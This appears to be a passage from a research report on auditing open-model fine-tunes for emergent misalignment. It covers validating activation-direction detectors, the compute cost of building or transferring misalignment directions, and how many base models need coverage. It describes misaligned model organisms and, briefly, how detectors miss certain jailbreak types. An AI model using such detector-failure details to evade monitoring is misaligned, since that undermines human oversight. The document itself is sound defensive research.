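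Harmless derivatives alone can't show how many misaligned ones a threshold misses, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out for a similar detector. To estimate that, the auditor needs at least a few derivatives of the target that are known to be misaligned, and a few give only a rough estimate. If a screen catches five out of five, the true catch rate could still be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence), and it takes 29 out of 29 to establish a rate of at least 90%. Making these derivatives also adds back some of the work that transfer was supposed to avoid.

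### How to validate a screen

The most informative test compares harmful and harmless fine-tunes on the same topic. Nghiem and colleagues took prompts from the extreme-sports dataset and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each. They fine-tuned four models on the dataset's reckless answers and, separately, on the safe ones. The reckless versions gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, and the safe versions at most 0.5%. But in Llama, the safe version had moved 72% as far as the reckless one in the space of the seven traits. The random-forest detectors, which use all seven scores rather than the distance alone, missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

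*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* offers more material for such tests, because all but one of its harmful datasets have a harmless counterpart with the same prompts and format. The auditor should check how the derivatives trained on the harmless datasets behave before using them, because flagging Ministral's secure-code derivative, for example, would not clearly be an error.

The harmless set should also include long fine-tunes. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models for longer on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on the main axis of change flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, although none reached the 6% limit for misaligned answers. Their detector also missed every dangerous checkpoint when fine-tuning began from an already misaligned model, probably because it measures change from the starting model. An auditor should therefore compare a derivative with the original release,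 not with an intermediate version of unknown history.

Detection tests, like steering tests, need random directions as a comparison. Nghiem and colleagues' random forest missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints with the real trait directions, 36.9% with directions for seven unrelated traits such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions. Because random directions caught more than half of the dangerous checkpoints, beating chance is not enough to show that a direction detects misalignment. When testing a transferred direction, the random ones should go through the same activation map and get their own thresholds. Syed's test of separation between families lacked this comparison.

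The screen should also be tested on kinds of harmful data that were not used to build it. When Nghiem and colleagues left all three harmful-advice datasets out of the training data, their detectors missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints from those datasets. When they left out extreme sports as well, the figure rose to 68.0%. The detectors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which were then trained on only three dangerous checkpoints in total, missed all the dangerous checkpoints they were tested on. The Mistral detector was trained on 65, from insecure code and from compliance with harmful requests, and missed only 1.9%. Having examples of misalignment in the target model can therefore matter more than having training data on the same subject as the test data.

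Improving a detector on one type of attack can make it worse on others. Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one type of jailbreak to a detector's reference data for Llama-3. The share of those attacks it caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average catch rate for the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. In Mistral, the same change lowered both rates. After any such change, the auditor has to repeat the test on every kind of harmful data and report the catch rate for each at a stated false-alarm rate.

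The final test should use derivatives that had no influence on the choice of map, layer, direction or threshold. It should also cover several versions of the screen, because one version may do well by luck. Tehabsim and colleagues re-ran a published detector with 50 random seeds. The seed determines, among other things, which reference examples the detector uses. By average AUROC, the published seed ranked first for three of the four models and second for the other.

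## What does a new direction for each base model cost, and what does transfer save?

Finding a misalignment direction for a new model takes so little work that transferring one from another model saves little in most cases. The usual argument for transfer is that it avoids repeated work. Sudakov and colleagues point out that open models are coming out ever faster, so researchers who rebuild their probes and steering vectors for each one have more and more work to do.

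The estimates below assume a chip that rents for $3 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100. Running text through a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because working out how to change the weights adds another 4.

### Making a misaligned model and computing its direction

Syed fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples. At an assumed 500 tokens per example, that is 3 million tokens, and for a model with 8 billion parameters the training takes

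$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (3\times10^{6}) = 1.44\times10^{17}$$

operations. The chip gets through them in 360 seconds, or 6 minutes, for about 30 cents.

The response contrast also needs misaligned answers. Li and colleagues' Olmo derivative gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time, so getting about 200 of them takes 4,500 answers, or 900,000 tokens at 200 tokens per answer. Generating tokens is slower than reading them because the model produces them one after another, so the table assumes a tenth of the normal speed. A final pass over the questions and answers, about 1.35 million tokens, collects activations from every layer at once, so the auditor can pick the layer that best separates held-out answers with almost no extra compute.

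| Step | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 2.78 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model organism | 6 min | 53 min | 35 h |
| Generate 4,500 answers | 6 min | 53 min | 35 h |
| Collect and average activations | 1 min | 8 min | 5 h |
| Total chip time | 13 min | 1.9 h | 75 h |
| Chip rental | $0.65 | $6 | $224 |
| Judging the answers | $9 | $9 | $9 |

The judge is the main expense for the two smaller models. It reads each answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. At 500 tokens per reading and $2 per million tokens, that comes to $9. Syed avoided this cost by counting code with a pattern-matching program, which made no errors on 60 answers he had labelled by hand, but such a program can't recognise malicious advice. His model contrast computes the direction by running 115 prompts through the base model and the derivative. This takes less than a second and requires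 no answers.

Real jobs take longer than these estimates. By the same arithmetic, collecting activations from two 8-billion-parameter models should have taken Jiralerspong and Bricken about 2 hours of chip time, but it took 72. Much of the difference is probably due to saving 100 million pairs of activations, which fine-tuning doesn't require. Still, it would be safer to allow an hour for each small fine-tune than 6 minutes.

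The last column of the table is for the largest open models, which reach 2.78 trillion parameters according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Its total of 75 hours assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Most models of this size use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. At that fraction, the total would be about 4 hours.

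Memory is a bigger problem at this size. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which fills 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any training starts. Together, those chips cost $210 an hour, so a day spent setting up the software costs about $5,000, far more than the computation. Transfer doesn't remove this cost, because the auditor has to run the large model to fit the map, and again to screen its derivatives.

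### Directions without fine-tuning

The prompt contrast takes even less compute. The model answers 20 questions under each of five evil and five harmless instructions, which produces 200 answers, or about 40,000 tokens. Generating them and collecting the activations takes about 18 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, 3 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model, and 1.8 hours for the largest. Judging the answers costs 40 cents.

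The resulting vector represents a model playing a villain, and researchers disagree about how closely that matches emergent misalignment. But an auditor can get this starting point from any base model that will follow the instructions, without a donor model.

Computing a direction for some behaviours doesn't require the model to generate answers. Kim and Han computed each of their directions from 100 positive and 100 negative prompts, with one pass per prompt. Their method for transferring a direction to a new model requires 300 anchor prompts, so it takes more passes through that model than computing the direction there would. Transfer saves only the labels, and labels for harmful requests are the same for every model.

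### What a map costs

Each transfer method has to run some text through both models. The table gives the time per model, assuming an anchor prompt has at most 75 tokens, a short text 25 and a conversation about 500.

| Method | Text | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor coordinates | 300 prompts | 1 s | 8 s |
| Ridge regression | 16,000 short texts | 16 s | 2 min |
| MATCHA | about 1,000 conversations | 20 s | 3 min |
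| Affine map, trained gradually | 10 million tokens | 7 min | 58 min |
| Crosscoder | 100 million tokens | 67 min | 10 h |

The figure for ridge regression includes the 3,200 texts Sadeghi and Becker set aside to choose the penalty, as well as the 12,800 they used for fitting. Solving for the matrix then takes about a second. The last three methods also require training the map itself, which took about 24 hours for the crosscoder.

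Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running a token through the model without training takes 2, so fine-tuning the target on 3 million tokens takes as much computation as running 9 million tokens through it. Including the generated answers and the final pass, the whole response contrast takes as much computation as running 19 million tokens through the target, whatever the target's size. An affine map fitted on 10 million tokens therefore uses about half as much computation in the target as a new direction does, and a crosscoder uses five times as much as a new direction.

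The number of maps matters too. If every one of $N$ models can be a donor for every other, transfer needs a map for each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs, which made 42 for Sudakov and colleagues' seven models. A shared space, such as Kim and Han's anchor coordinates, requires only one set of activations per model, so those seven models would need seven sets. For 161 models, transfer would need 25,760 pairwise maps, or 161 sets of activations with a shared space.

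An auditor with one good donor needs only $N-1$ maps. Even with many donors, each model has to process the texts only once, and 25,760 ridge regressions at a second each would take about 7 hours. Mapping many pairs becomes expensive when each map requires long training. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder took 96 chip-hours in total, or $288 at the assumed price. Connecting one donor to 160 targets this way would cost about $46,000, whereas computing a new direction in each target would cost about $1,600 if they all had 8 billion parameters.

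Kim and Han's approach scales best. They report that two donors are enough to approximate a direction, so an auditor would need model organisms in two base models and 300 prompts in each other base model. But the method worked poorly in Gemma.

### Validation needs the model organism anyway

These estimates don't include checking that a direction works, which costs more than the roughly $10 needed to compute it. By the earlier estimates, establishing a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate takes 29 misaligned derivatives and 299 harmless ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, making all 328 would take 33 hours and cost about $100 at 6 minutes each, or nearly $1,000 at an hour each.

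A transferred direction needs the same tests, and arguably stricter ones, because the map can also fail. Once the auditor has made even one misaligned derivative of the target to test a transferred direction, finding the target's own direction takes only the answers and a final pass. If the auditor makes none, the screen's catch rate in that base model remains unknown.

Success in one model family was a poor predictor of success in another. Syed's transfers were unstable in Gemma, and the detectors that Nghiem and colleagues moved to larger models worked well in Phi-4 but not in Qwen2.5-14B. An auditor could save money by validating the map in a few base models and trusting it in the rest if maps failed rarely and predictably, but these results suggest they don't.

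A less accurate detector also costs money every day. Hugging Face, the main public site for open models, says developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026 (quoted by Constellation Research). Suppose 1% of 200 new derivatives are misaligned, and the screen has to catch 90% of those. With the error rates estimated earlier from truthfulness and sentiment probes, the target's own probe would raise about 16 false alarms a day and a transferred probe 42 to 69. If checking each alarm takes 1,000 judged answers and costs $2, the transferred probe costs an extra $52 to $106 a day. In three to six weeks, that would add up to the cost of 200 new directions.

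Syed also recommends probing within each model for audits, but because of the failed specificity controls rather than the cost.

### How many base models are there to cover?

Most new derivatives, meaning fine-tunes and adapters, come from a few model families. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 widely used open language models and counted the derivatives built on them, leaving out copies repackaged for personal computers. In February 2026, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives, Llama for 11% and Gemma for about 10%.

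But a family contains many base models, and each needs its own direction. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models and that others have built more than 300,000 derivatives from them. Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives, about half as many. The total also depends on what counts as a derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes an IBM model with 18 direct descendants, only five of them fine-tunes. The others are compressed copies, which should behave much like the original.

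The best count by individual model is in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, July 2025), which started from models used in applications on Hugging Face and traced the models fine-tuned from them. Of the 109,211 models found, 90.1% descended from 161. Each of the top 26 had more than 1,000 descendants, and each of the other 135 had more than 100. Those 135 therefore had at least 13,500 descendants between them, which leaves at most 78% of the sample for the top 26. Raising coverage from there to 90% takes several times as many directions.

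For today's language models, the number could be lower than 161 because the sample includes image generators, which don't need a misalignment direction of this kind. Laufer and colleagues found that one of these, FLUX.1-dev, had the most direct descendants of any model on the site. The number could also be higher, because Ma and colleagues trace everything back to the original release, so a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version can count as one. Tsatsos's results suggest that one direction might serve both, but each would need its own threshold. Developers have also released many models since the sample was taken. A reasonable guess is 100 to 300 directions for 90% of derivatives.

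At $10 each, 200 directions would cost about $2,000. Making them from four kinds of harmful data, to avoid relying on a single kind, would cost $8,000. Validation would add about $20,000, or nearly ten times that if each fine-tune took an hour. These figures are based on models of about 8 billion parameters. That is a reasonable assumption for most of the list, since models below 10 billion account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

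An auditor could also start with the derivatives that people use. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of Hugging Face repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have each been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Use is also concentrated in a few base models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters and their compressed versions accounted for 32.9 million of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads.

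Before using a direction, the auditor has to know which base model a derivative came from, and the labels on public sites are unreliable. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) could identify a base for only 53,027 of 196,211 language models, and even then only its general type, such as Llama. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) tested a random sample of 80 public adapters from two families, and only six passed an audit for the base model the researchers had searched under. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base model, sometimes another version of the same release.

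Another 18% of the adapters had weights so close to zero that they changed almost nothing. An auditor who collects public adapters to set a threshold should leave those out, because they score like the base model and would make the threshold look safer than it is. Both kinds of error affect transferred directions just as much, since a map is also specific to a particular base model.

### When would transfer still pay?

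Transfer saves the most when the target model is very large. In a model with 2.78 trillion parameters, ridge regression on 16,000 short texts would take about 1.5 hours of chip time, compared with up to 75 hours for the full response contrast, and it avoids training a model spread over 70 chips. But the prompt contrast also avoids the training and takes only 1.8 hours. Transfer is therefore worth considering when the auditor wants a direction from a real misaligned fine-tune and can't make one. Very large models are a small part of the screening problem, since models above 100 billion parameters receive 1% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's recent downloads at about 55 times those of Moonshot, which publishes mostly very large models.

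Speed is a weaker reason for transfer. A map could be ready within minutes of a new release, but computing a new direction for an 8-billion-parameter model takes only 13 minutes, or a few hours with realistic overheads. A new model also has few derivatives to check on its first day. Transfer helps more when fine-tuning tools don't yet support the new model's architecture. It is often possible to run a new model before it is possible to train it, so an auditor could use a transferred direction until they have made a model organism.

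Transfer could also help when a behaviour is hard to produce in the target. Small models often don't become misaligned when trained on insecure code, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any of the datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Other behaviours may be expensive to produce. If a behaviour appears only in long tasks that cost $5 each to run, 1,000 examples cost $5,000 per base model, and reusing a donor's examples saves nearly all of that. But the auditor then has few or no positive cases in the target to test the result on. A handful of cases may still be enough to make transfer useful, as it was for harmful requests in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*.

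The last case is an auditor who wants many directions, since one map can transfer all of them. If a map costs $F$ and computing each new direction in the target costs $c$, the map pays for itself after $F/c$ directions, leaving validation aside. A $288 crosscoder takes about 30 directions to pay for itself against the response contrast, at about $10 per direction, and roughly 700 against the prompt contrast, at about 40 cents. A ridge map between two small models costs a few cents of chip time, so it pays for itself with the first direction that works. An auditor who already has a library of donor directions might as well try them all in each new base model, then spend about $10 each on new directions for the behaviours that matter most.
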